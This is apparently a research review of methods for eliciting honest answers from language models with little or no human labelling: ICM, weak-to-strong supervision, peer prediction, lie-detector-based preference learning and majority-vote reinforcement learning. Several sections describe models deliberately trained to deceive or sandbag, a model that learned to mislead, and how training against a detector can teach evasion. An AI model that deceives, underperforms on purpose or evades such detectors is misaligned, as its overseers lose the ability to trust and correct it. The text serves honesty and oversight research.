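On TruthfulQA and GSM8K, ICM comes within 1.1 points of the reference labels, a gap close to the margins of error. It also does better than labels from GPT-4o, a larger commercial model that had learned from human feedback.

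ICM's win over human labels on Alpaca is less impressive than it sounds, because one person labeled each training pair, while the test labels were the majority verdict of four. ICM therefore predicted the majority verdict better than single annotators' labels did, and using four annotators per training pair might have closed the gap. Alpaca also measures people's preferences rather than truth.

In a fourth task, the model had to identify which of two blog posts was written by a man. It reached 80.5% accuracy with reference labels and 79.7% with ICM, while five human annotators averaged about 60%. A model can evidently be much better than people at a task, and ICM can elicit that ability when human labels would be of little use. In this task, however, the correct answers were known because the bloggers had stated their gender.

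Wen and colleagues were sceptical of their results at first, so they reran the algorithm on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code on another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also considered whether the Llama models had seen the test answers during pretraining, and argued that this was less worrying because the models' accuracy was near chance before training. That argument is weak, because ICM is designed to bring out knowledge that doesn't show up in a model's answers before training, and this could include memorised test answers.

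Another possible explanation was that these tasks tolerate bad labels, so any mostly correct set would have worked. To check this, Wen and colleagues started with correct labels and randomly flipped some until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. When they used each set as examples in a prompt, ICM's labels always did substantially better. They suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task, so even the wrong ones follow a pattern the model can use.

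The same finding also suggests a risk for honesty training. Mistakes that follow the model's own understanding do not cancel out over many examples as random mistakes do, so training on them may make the model more certain of its misconceptions.

Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and counted that one as the better poem. The model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because a pretrained model has no reason to think that mentioning the sun makes a poem better. ICM can find a concept only if the concept is salient, meaning that the model readily picks it out from the data and the task description. A developer whose standard of honesty differs from the usual one, for example by counting a misleading but literally true statement as a lie, would still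 have to teach that standard or describe it very clearly.

### An assistant trained on its own judgments

ICM can also supply the labels for a reward model, which then scores an assistant's responses in reinforcement learning. The original algorithm can't handle commercial training data, because hundreds of conversations won't fit in a prompt when a single one may run to thousands of tokens. Wen and colleagues designed a variant that uses fine-tuning instead. It divides the data into parts, trains a copy of the model on all but one part, and uses that copy to relabel the remaining part. Where labels contradict each other, the algorithm keeps the one the model is most confident in.

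In the June 2025 version of the experiment, Claude 3 Haiku labelled 6,000 pairs of responses with ICM. A first reward model trained on these pairs then labelled the rest of a set of nearly 400,000, and the final reward model was trained on the whole set. It scored 75.0% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better response higher, compared with 72.2% for a reward model trained on human labels. After 20,000 episodes of reinforcement learning (scored attempts by the model), the resulting assistant won 60% of head-to-head comparisons with one trained with human supervision. The commercial Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer and with a better reward model, won 92% of its comparisons with the same human-supervised assistant.

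A later version of the paper used a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and the results were more modest. The reward model learned from 5,000 self-labelled pairs, and reinforcement learning ran for 250,000 episodes. On average, the resulting assistant matched one trained on production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

The reward models show a similar change. With 5,000 pairs, self-generated labels did slightly better than human ones for Claude 3.5 Haiku and worse for Claude 4 Sonnet. On two hard parts of RewardBench, most reward models were close to chance, but the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66%. ICM can only use information a model already has, whereas good human labels can add to it. Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised methods to work better than human labels once models are far better than people at the task. For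 now, the benefit is clearest where human labels are scarce. Training on 5,000 self-labelled pairs beat training on 512 human-labelled ones by 15 points for Haiku and 6 for Sonnet.

The experiment shows that self-generated labels can support commercial-scale training, but it did not test honesty. A production reward model scored the assistants' responses, so a high score means that the responses resemble ones people liked. Nobody checked whether the Sonnet assistant's factual claims were true, whether its confidence matched its accuracy, or whether it would lie under pressure. In the earlier Haiku run, the task was to pick the response that was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", so the labels do not separate honesty from helpfulness and harmlessness.

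### Simpler methods that do almost as well

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published a re-examination of ICM on the same datasets. They broke the algorithm into components and tested the simpler ones without the search for mutual predictability. They measured each method by how much of the available improvement it achieved:

gap recovered = (method − untrained) ÷ (reference labels − untrained)

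Even prompts with randomly labelled examples recovered 53% to 93% of the gap. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right about 51% of the time with no examples, 61% with four randomly labelled ones and 68% with sixteen correctly labelled ones, so random labels recovered 10 of the 17 points, or 59%. Random labels contain no information about which solutions are right, but the examples still show the model the task and the answer format. Part of ICM's improvement over an untrained model also comes from conveying the task and format.

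Bootstrapping builds on this by having the model first label some statements without any examples in the prompt. A balanced sample of those labels then serves as examples for labeling a second batch, which in turn provides examples for the next. On GSM8K, accuracy took two rounds to improve much. Using only the most confident labels as examples added little after several rounds.

Shrivastava and colleagues also enforced consistency after each round. For each maths problem, the solution that the model rated most likely to be true kept the label "true", as did any others with the same answer, and the rest were labelled false. If the model rated every solution more likely false than true, all were labelled false. Bootstrapping and consistency together recovered 83% to 100% of the gap with prompting and 91% to 99% with fine-tuning. By the same measure, ICM recovered about 97% on TruthfulQA and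 96% on GSM8K, based on Wen and colleagues' published figures.

The comparison slightly favours the simpler methods because Shrivastava and colleagues fixed a prompt error for their own methods but could not rerun ICM with the fix. The prompts in the original code ended with a space, which Llama models normally treat as the beginning of the next word. After "The capital of France is" plus a space, the model continued with a number instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved accuracy a little when the prompt had no examples and more when it had randomly labelled ones, so ICM might also have done better with the fix.

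The researcher who mentored the re-examination was at first enthusiastic about ICM in the discussion under its forum announcement, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, but later added a note doubting that mutual predictability was essential. Another person replicating the work reported there that consistency and words such as "truthfulness" in the task description seemed to matter much more. Wen and colleagues' own results partly conflict with this. Removing the consistency term made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse, and they regard mutual predictability as the main reason for ICM's success. On Alpaca, though, the search without the consistency term almost always ended by giving everything the same label.

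These positions differ less than they appear to, because bootstrapping uses mutual predictability indirectly. Each statement gets the label with the highest probability under the model given earlier labels, so the set becomes more predictable even if no one measures its predictability. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues make this connection precise by defining coherence as the joint log-probability of a set of answers. They show that simple bootstrapping samples sets of labels approximately in proportion to their joint probability, while ICM optimizes a variant in which every label depends on all the others.

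An example with two statements shows how the variant differs. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to both being false, 0.1 to both being true, and 0 to a mixture. Each label is then certain given the other, so mutual predictability is 0, the maximum, for both pairs of labels. Coherence is log₂ 0.9 = −0.15 when both are false and log₂ 0.1 = −3.32 when both are true. Mutual predictability measures only how well labels support one another, so an implausible set can still score highly. Philosophers have raised a similar worry about circularity in reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and judgments until they agree.

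Qiu, Ismail and colleagues also point out that the supervision in these methods comes from pretraining. The model learned what "true" means, and which claims to call true, from text that people wrote. ICM saves the work of labelling a new dataset, but it still depends on human judgment, including human mistakes.

### How TruthfulQA gives away answers

Shrivastava and colleagues also report a more specific problem, that the consistency rule in Wen and colleagues' TruthfulQA experiments came from the answer key. Two candidate answers to a question had to get the same label if the key gave them the same label, and opposite labels if it didn't. Wen and colleagues had described a different rule, that two different answers to a question cannot both be correct.

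One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. The candidate answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all marked false in the key. Under the rule that Wen and colleagues described, at most one of the four can be true, which leaves five possible labellings. Under the rule from the key, they must all be true or all be false. They can't all be true because they contradict one another, so this rule nearly determines the right labels. A model that knows only that London is a capital could also use this rule to label the other three correctly.

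More generally, the rule sorts the candidates for each question into a right group and a wrong group, and the model only has to decide which is which. If it is sure about one answer, it can label all the rest. Removing the labels from the data file, as Wen and colleagues did in their check, would not have fixed this if the groups were still in the file.

The leak affects the model's training labels. The test statements are new, and no rule ties their labels together. Wen and colleagues' result without the consistency term also suggests that the leak explains only part of ICM's accuracy. But 90.9% is not a clean measure of training without labels on TruthfulQA, which is the closest of the three main tasks to factual honesty. GSM8K does not have this problem, because anyone can see whether two solutions give different answers.

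### More data and failed reruns

GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled training items as the original experiments used. Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with about 30,000 items instead of about 2,000. Accuracy with reference labels rose by about 10 points. The self-labelling methods did not improve in most cases, and in some their accuracy fell to 50–55% within one or two passes through the data.

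The collapses occurred when the model kept generating new labels as it trained, so its mistakes could feed into the next batch of labels. Generating all the labels once, before training, avoided the collapses, but the extra data still didn't help. Shrivastava and colleagues explain that self-generated labels can only bring out knowledge already in the model, whereas a large labelled set adds to it. Near-parity at 2,000 items is therefore weak evidence of parity in training runs of the size that developers use. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM itself on the larger sets.

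Computing time was one reason. Each time ICM considers a label, it has to recompute the probability of every label assigned so far. Labelling n statements in one search takes at least n²/2 runs of the model, or about 33,000 for 256 statements and 3.3 million for 2,560. Labelling 256 statements took hours with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four high-end chips. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 statements from the same dataset in about 40 minutes.

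Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to reproduce the original results with Wen and colleagues' published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, before the search had labelled all 256 statements. On the blog-author task, accuracy reached about 65% and then drifted down to about 60%. Without correct labels, a developer would not know when to stop the search. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems.

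The original authors confirmed that these reruns used the same settings as their own experiments, which makes a simple configuration error less likely but leaves the difference unexplained. In a separate forum comment that didn't address the reruns, Wen argued that unsupervised and weakly supervised elicitation can scale to tasks beyond human ability.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues later treated unsupervised elicitation as a baseline to improve on in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026). They tuned a simple version of it by hand, along with several other methods, on tasks they had designed to resist memorisation and shortcuts. Most of these baselines recovered only about a fifth of the gap between a weak teacher's accuracy and that of a strong model trained on correct labels. A share of this gap isn't directly comparable with the 91% to 99% above, but the result suggests that the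 original datasets were easy for this kind of method.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, an independent team (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) did get ICM to work on moral judgments with four open models. On the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced verdicts on everyday conduct, its labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. Results on a second benchmark varied by topic. For the smaller Llama model, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense cases, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons, where the model judges which of two situations is more pleasant. The preprint also reports that a reward model trained on ICM's labels was 71% to 75% accurate, close to the accuracy of one trained on human labels.

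These results make it unlikely that ICM works only for its inventors, but they don't explain the collapses. They also depend on what counts as a right answer. "Accuracy" on the Norm Bank means agreement with crowdworkers, so a method that finds the most common opinion will do well whether or not that opinion is correct. Another test counts how often a model fails to affirm that people of various identities have basic rights. ICM cut the failure rate from 12.0% for pretrained models to 4.1%. But when ICM goes wrong it gives every statement the same label, and labelling them all true would apparently have cut the failure rate to zero.

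### From labelling statements to making them

ICM's accuracy figures measure whether a model can recognise a true statement that someone else has written. A truthful speaker must also use this ability when choosing what to say. The sales assistant that assures a customer the watch is waterproof could still correctly label "This watch is waterproof" as false. In the true-or-false experiments, the trained model never had to answer a question in its own words and never had a reason to mislead anyone, so the experiments provide no evidence of sincerity.

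A good classifier could still help train a model to be sincere. A developer could compare its estimate of what the model believes with what the model asserts, or use the classifier as a reward model that penalizes assertions it labels false. Its errors would matter more in a reward model than in a test. If it mislabels 9% of statements, reinforcement learning will favour false claims it labels true over true claims it labels false. ICM's errors also tend to match the model's own understanding, so the reward would be least reliable where the model is confidently wrong.

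Calibrated honesty needs more than a true or false label. Wen and colleagues' method trains on "True" or "False" without any measure of doubt, and they report accuracy but no calibration error. In the discussion under the announcement, the mentor of the re-examination suggested that a developer could ask the classifier to judge statements about probability, such as "the chance of this event is between 40% and 50%". An accurate classifier of such statements would provide calibrated forecasts even if its own probabilities were poorly calibrated. But these statements are much harder to judge accurately than a maths solution.

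It is also uncertain whether ICM labels statements by their truth or by what informed people usually say. TruthfulQA offers some evidence for truth, because its false answers are popular misconceptions and a model that followed popular belief would accept many of them. However, the pretraining text contains plenty of articles that debunk these misconceptions, so truth and educated opinion give the same labels on such questions. The mentor's enthusiasm for the approach depended on a harder case, in which a model can accurately predict what people want to hear but represents something else as true. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, have since built datasets in which other features are more salient than truth, and every existing method they tried did significantly worse on them.

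## Weaker models as supervisors of stronger ones

A model that labels its own training data may settle on a concept other than truth. Labels from a weaker supervisor can point it to the right one. Even if a third of those labels are wrong, the rest show the stronger model what kind of judgment to make. But the stronger model may also learn the supervisor's mistakes, or learn to give whatever answer the supervisor will accept.

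### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how people could supervise models far more capable than themselves. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, had no such models to study. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. Each experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on correct labels, and have it label new examples.
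2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best it can do (the ceiling).

They summarized the result as

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 70% of the time, the student 78% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 8 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling model, or 40%. It would have recovered none of them if it had copied the teacher perfectly.

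The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. Students nearly always did better than their teachers, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 language datasets covering topics such as ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the smallest teachers, but sometimes more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. When predicting which of ChatGPT's responses people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%. This last result is the least encouraging for honesty training, because developers use this kind of prediction to train assistants.

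Burns and colleagues improved the language results with a loss that lets the student disagree with its teacher:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, teacher's label) + α × CE(student, student's own yes or no)

CE is cross-entropy, a measure of how far the student's probability is from a target. Combining the two terms has the same effect as training on a weighted average of the two targets. If the teacher gives a claim a 0.3 probability of being true, the student leans towards true, and α is 0.6, the combined target is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.72, which is above 0.5, so the student keeps its answer. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

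The same loss also makes the student more confident when its own answer is wrong. Burns and colleagues judged the loss by the student's accuracy, so the improvement is not evidence that the student is more honest about how certain it is.

### Why a student can outdo its teacher

A pretrained student may already know how to do the task, in which case the labels only need to show which task it is. The student may also know things the teacher doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this to explain how a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%.

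Limited data also helps, because a student that sees few examples cannot fully imitate its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies this effect in linear regression. With unlimited data, plain training on the teacher's labels should produce an exact copy of the teacher, including its mistakes.

Burns and colleagues found clear signs that students copied their teachers' errors. In many cases, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the student agrees with it on 80, the student must have repeated at least ten of the teacher's errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. Stopping training at the peak would have raised recovery on the language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding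 the peak requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

Unlabelled data cannot reveal whether a student will improve on its teacher. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example with three features of each question, u, z and v, which are 1 or −1 at random. The teacher's labels follow the rule 2u + z + v. The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. The truth follows one of two opposite rules:

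| True rule | Teacher's mean squared error | Student's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Both rows have the same teacher labels and the same student answers. But the student does worse than its teacher in the first row, where it misses something the teacher got right, and better in the second, where it doesn't repeat one of the teacher's errors.

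A few correct labels can be enough to choose among several teachers. Li and Cai prove that the number needed depends on how many teachers there are and how their students differ, not on the size of the student's internal representation. Their proofs cover only students whose predictions depend linearly on the training labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model.

There are also reasons why future systems might copy more of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues point out that a superhuman model will probably be good at modelling human behaviour, including human error, whereas the student models in their experiments may have had no ready-made representation of a small model's mistakes. The students' pretraining text also included human examples of good performance on the tasks. A superhuman model's knowledge may have no such counterpart in its training text,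 which could make it harder to elicit.

### Learning which weak labels to trust

Another way to limit copying is to discard the teacher's bad labels before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small neural network to estimate whether each label is correct. Its input is the teacher's final-layer activation at the last token of the answer. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

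This table gives the accuracy of some of the students, in percent. For each task, the three training sets had the same number of examples:

| Task | Teacher and student | Before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| AIME mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
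| MATH-500 mathematics | Gemma3-1B, Llama3.1-8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

On MATH-500, unfiltered labels made the student worse, but filtered labels improved it almost as much as correct labels did. On AIME, filtering made little difference.

Burns and colleagues measure recovery from the teacher's accuracy, while Uzunoğlu and colleagues later measured it from the student's accuracy before training. The newer measure is the better guide to what the labels add. In the first row of the table, the teacher's accuracy is 43.1%, so by the older measure the student had recovered 81% of the gap before training. Training on unfiltered labels would count as 83% recovery by that measure and 12% by the newer one.

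In chess, the student did better when trained on the trusted labels than on correct ones, mainly because of which puzzles the function selected. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the correct ones, the student scored 43.6%. A developer with correct labels could therefore get nearly the same benefit by choosing the same puzzles.

The method needs correct labels to train the trust function, but a developer can train it in a field where labels are plentiful and use it to filter examples in one where they are scarce. On chess, the function's AUROC was 0.76 with 100 labelled examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. With the Qwen teachers, a function trained on the MATH collection still had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83 on harder problems. But a function trained on chess had an AUROC of only 0.556 on multiple-choice questions, so a developer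 needs labels from tasks with a similar format.

The multiple-choice results probably overstate how well trust transfers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the filtering function on about 100,000 questions from MMLU's training split. MMLU has only about 16,000 exam questions of its own, and its creators filled the training split with questions from other collections, including ARC and OpenBookQA. Three of the five target datasets are OpenBookQA and the two parts of ARC, so the function had probably been trained on the correct labels for many of the questions it was filtering. That would explain why its AUROC was at least 0.996 on those three datasets and only 0.69 to 0.85 on the other two. The mathematics and chess results do not have this problem.

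A developer also has to decide how many labels to keep. For the multiple-choice tests, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the answer key to count how many labels the teacher got right, then kept that number of labels, up to 2,000. They also describe how to set a threshold using a small labelled sample of the target questions.

### Peer prediction with a very small expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen tested whether training on peer prediction scores could make a deceptive model truthful again. These scores measure how much one answer helps an expert model predict another answer.

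The researchers created the deceptive model by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive model-written answers. To get material for the repair, they had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer questions on subjects from mathematics to law, and instructed one copy to give false but convincing answers. The expert, SmolLM-135M, had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the size of the models it scored.

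The researchers then paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones, which gave 120,000 pairs. They trained the deceptive model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. They used the answer key only to measure accuracy, which was 50.8% before any of this training:

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after peer prediction training | Share of the loss regained |
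|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

For comparison, Qiu, Carroll and Allen had a model judge rate each answer from 1 to 10 and built the training pairs from those ratings. Peer prediction with the tiny expert restored more accuracy than either a judge of the same size or one with 7 billion parameters.

The experiment's design made the deceptive model easier to repair than it would be in practice. Three of the four copies were trying to answer truthfully, and none had gone through the deceptive training, so the deceptive model could recover by imitating an undamaged version of itself. A developer whose only model had learned to deceive would have no such version. The scores did help, since the judges worked with the same kind of material and did worse. But the experiment does not show how well peer prediction would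 work if most of the available answers were deceptive.

### When a weak judge does worse than chance

In a separate test, Qiu, Carroll and Allen used the scores to tell honest participants from deceptive ones. Predictions based on a model judge's ratings were worse than random guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. The deceptive participants were instructed to be convincing, and a small judge that can't check an answer may rate it highly because it sounds good. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size.

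The method even worked better as the gap in capability between the models grew. Qiu, Carroll and Allen explain that a capable expert can work out most of the answer by itself and gains little from seeing another model's. A weak expert relies more on the answer it sees, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score.

The reverse is a problem for larger experts. In another test, the researchers measured how well the scores predicted whether individual answers were correct:

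| Size of expert or judge | Correlation, peer prediction | Correlation, model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With a 7-billion-parameter expert, peer prediction tended to score wrong answers above correct ones, and asking a model of the same size to judge the answers directly worked better. Qiu, Carroll and Allen recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best one, which requires some correctness labels.

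Results also varied by subject. Across the topics within each field, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The negative correlation in general knowledge is a serious weakness because much of the research on factual honesty uses general-knowledge questions. One possible reason for the difference is that reasoning problems involve steps that help the expert predict another answer, while isolated facts have no such steps.

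### Do models trained to deceive resemble models that learned to?

The deceptive Llama model learned from examples of deception, whereas a model in ordinary training might learn to deceive because deception earned it a higher reward. Such a model could be honest most of the time and lie only when it was unlikely to be caught. Training that corrects a general habit of giving false answers might leave this selective strategy intact. The fine-tuned Llama model still had 34% accuracy after 7,000 steps, so it had learned an imperfect habit of answering wrongly rather than a consistent policy of lying.

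Qiu, Carroll and Allen partly addressed this by testing MisleadLM, a model that other researchers had trained on human feedback and that had learned to mislead people without being told to. Peer prediction again distinguished it from honest models, and again did so better with weaker experts. This makes the detection results more convincing, but not the repair results, because Qiu and colleagues did not try to make MisleadLM truthful.

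Weak supervision has also been tested against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that fine-tuning combined with reinforcement learning, both under weak supervision, reliably restored the performance of models trained to sandbag. Here too, researchers trained the behaviour into the models in order to study it. Such models are useful because the researchers know what the models could do before, but these models may be easier to correct than one that developed the behaviour because it was rewarded.

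### Lie detectors that decide what experts review

A developer can keep expert reviewers but reserve them for suspicious responses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) introduced a procedure for this called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). The detector is a probe on the model's activations. An expensive, trusted reviewer scores the responses that the detector flags as deceptive, and a cheaper reviewer that is easier to fool scores the rest. The scores determine which response in each pair counts as better, and the developer trains a reward model on the pairs for reinforcement learning.

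Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, tested SOLiD on larger models in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). Their main dataset, DolusChat, has 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful response and a deceptive one.

No people reviewed the responses. The study simulated both kinds of reviewer by giving an unflagged lie 2 points, a truthful response 1 point and a flagged lie −1 point, and then choosing the better response at random with

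Pr(truth preferred) = e^(truth's points) ÷ [e^(truth's points) + e^(lie's points)]

The simulated reviewers preferred a lie to the truth 73% of the time when the detector missed the lie and 12% of the time when the detector caught it.

Larger models deceived less. With a detector set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend was clear when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, but weaker below that. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran few experiments on the largest model, so the 14% is less certain than the overall trend.

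Some of the remaining deception may come from the simulated reviewers. Even when the detector catches 99% of lies, the formula makes the lie the preferred response in about one pair in eight. The procedure fine-tunes the model on the preferred responses before reinforcement learning, so the model trains on many lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a model's deceptiveness after this fine-tuning predicted its final deceptiveness about as well as the reward model's preference for lies did. More reliable reviewers might produce a more honest model with the same detector.

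Training against a detector can also teach a model to evade it, so SOLiD uses the detector only to label data and never as a direct reward.

### When the detector's training data don't match

Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained detectors on other datasets and applied them to DolusChat. These detectors kept undetected deception about as low as the matched one did, but they flagged far more honest responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues give these rates for detectors set to catch 90% of lies:

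| Detector's training data | Honest Llama responses flagged | Honest Qwen responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat (matched) | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | at least 43% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | not reported |

False alarms add to the reviewing that the method is meant to reduce. Suppose a developer has 10,000 responses, of which 200 are lies. Any detector in the table would send about 180 of the lies to the trusted reviewers. The matched Llama detector would also send them about 30 honest responses, and the Qwen detector trained on MASK would send more than 4,200.

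A similar problem arose when a detector was trained on responses that the model being tested hadn't written. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on the original DolusChat responses, which other models or people had written, and applied it to responses that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had produced itself. At the strictest settings, the detector flagged more than half of the truthful responses. Training it on the Llama model's own responses largely fixed this.

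### Removing the trusted reviewers

A variant, SOLiD-Defer, sends no responses to trusted reviewers and gives every flagged response −1 point, even a truthful one. When detectors caught at least 90% of lies, undetected deception was roughly 10% to 20% with or without trusted reviewers. Results were noisier with less sensitive detectors.

In one test, a detector trained on MASK flagged about half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful responses, and the paper reports no loss of honesty, even though this version directly penalizes truthful responses that are flagged. The scoring formula may explain this result. If the detector catches 99% of lies and flags half of the truthful responses at random, the truthful response still wins about 69% of comparisons, down from 87% with no false alarms, so the reward model gets a weaker signal that still favors honesty. If the detector flagged everything,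 the truthful response would win only half of the comparisons, and the reward model would learn nothing about honesty from the labels. Mismatched Qwen detectors came close to flagging everything at their strictest settings, and Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that this version depends on a low rate of false alarms.

Even without reviewers, the detector needs reliable labels because it learns from responses that someone has marked truthful or deceptive. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that the detector in the 2025 study learned from 5% of the DolusChat response pairs, or about 3,000. The alternative datasets, MASK with 1,000 examples and TrueFalseFacts with 612 statements, were smaller and led to the false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues advise developers to focus on varied detector data that match the responses they will fine-tune on.

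DolusChat is also easier than many real cases. Every comparison pairs a truthful response with a deceptive one, and the conversation always includes the background facts needed to tell them apart. A reviewer who read the whole conversation could therefore spot the deception without access to the model's activations. The study did not include reasoning models or test whether the training harmed other abilities.

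The study's definition of deception covers more than insincerity. In one example, an assistant knows that an activist's personal data have leaked to the company she is protesting against, and she asks how the preparations are going. A response that praises the preparations and leaves out the leak counts as deceptive, although it may contain nothing the model believes to be false. Anthropic likewise notes that a lie detector scores assertions, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting a falsehood.

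## Reinforcement learning on a model's own majority answer

Reinforcement learning can also take its reward from the model's own samples, rather than from a separate lie detector or weak judge like those above. The model answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) named this test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions, without their answers. Most studies of it measure accuracy, which doesn't show its effect on calibrated honesty. Rewarding agreement also removes the disagreement between samples that would have revealed the model's doubt.

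### Votes, reworded questions and confidence

*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for reinforcement learning with few labels, sorts these rewards by the source of the signal. Test-time reinforcement learning takes a vote among the model's answers to one question. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also gives the model a reworded version of the question and rewards answers that agree across the two wordings, so a quirk of phrasing is less likely to decide the vote.

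Other methods have no target answer and reward confidence directly. Intuitor rewards self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. EM-RL rewards low entropy, meaning the model puts most of its probability on a few continuations.

### A question that splits 60–40

Suppose 60% of a model's samples give one wrong answer and 40% give the right one. The wrong answer wins the vote, so every sample that gives it earns 1 and every right answer earns 0. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that a full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant:

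new odds = e^(1/β) × old odds

Here β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Real training takes only part of this step each time. If each round doubles the odds, the shares change like this:

| Rounds | Share of the majority answer | Accuracy if the majority is wrong | Accuracy if the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
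| 2 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The model's confidence, measured as the majority answer's share, rises from 0.6 towards 1 whether that answer is right or wrong. Accuracy falls from 0.4 towards 0 if the answer is wrong and rises from 0.6 towards 1 if it is right. He et al. prove this convergence assuming that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises its share.

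With few samples, the vote can by chance pick an answer other than the model's most common one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this sampling error from cases where the model's most common answer is wrong. On the 60–40 question, the right answer wins outright about 17% of the time with eight samples and about 4% with 64. Drawing more samples therefore reduces sampling error, but it also makes the vote more likely to pick a wrong answer when that is the model's most common one.

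Training can raise accuracy on a dataset while ruining calibration. For example, a model's sampled answers might split 60–40 between two options on each of 100 questions, with the majority answer right on 60 of them. Before training, the model is perfectly calibrated, because answers with a 60% share are right 60% of the time and answers with a 40% share are right 40% of the time. A single sample is right 52% of the time. After training, the model always gives the majority answer, so accuracy rises to 60%, but confidence is 100% on every question. The calibration error rises from 0 to 0.4, and confidence no longer helps identify the 40 wrong answers.

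### Accuracy gains without labels

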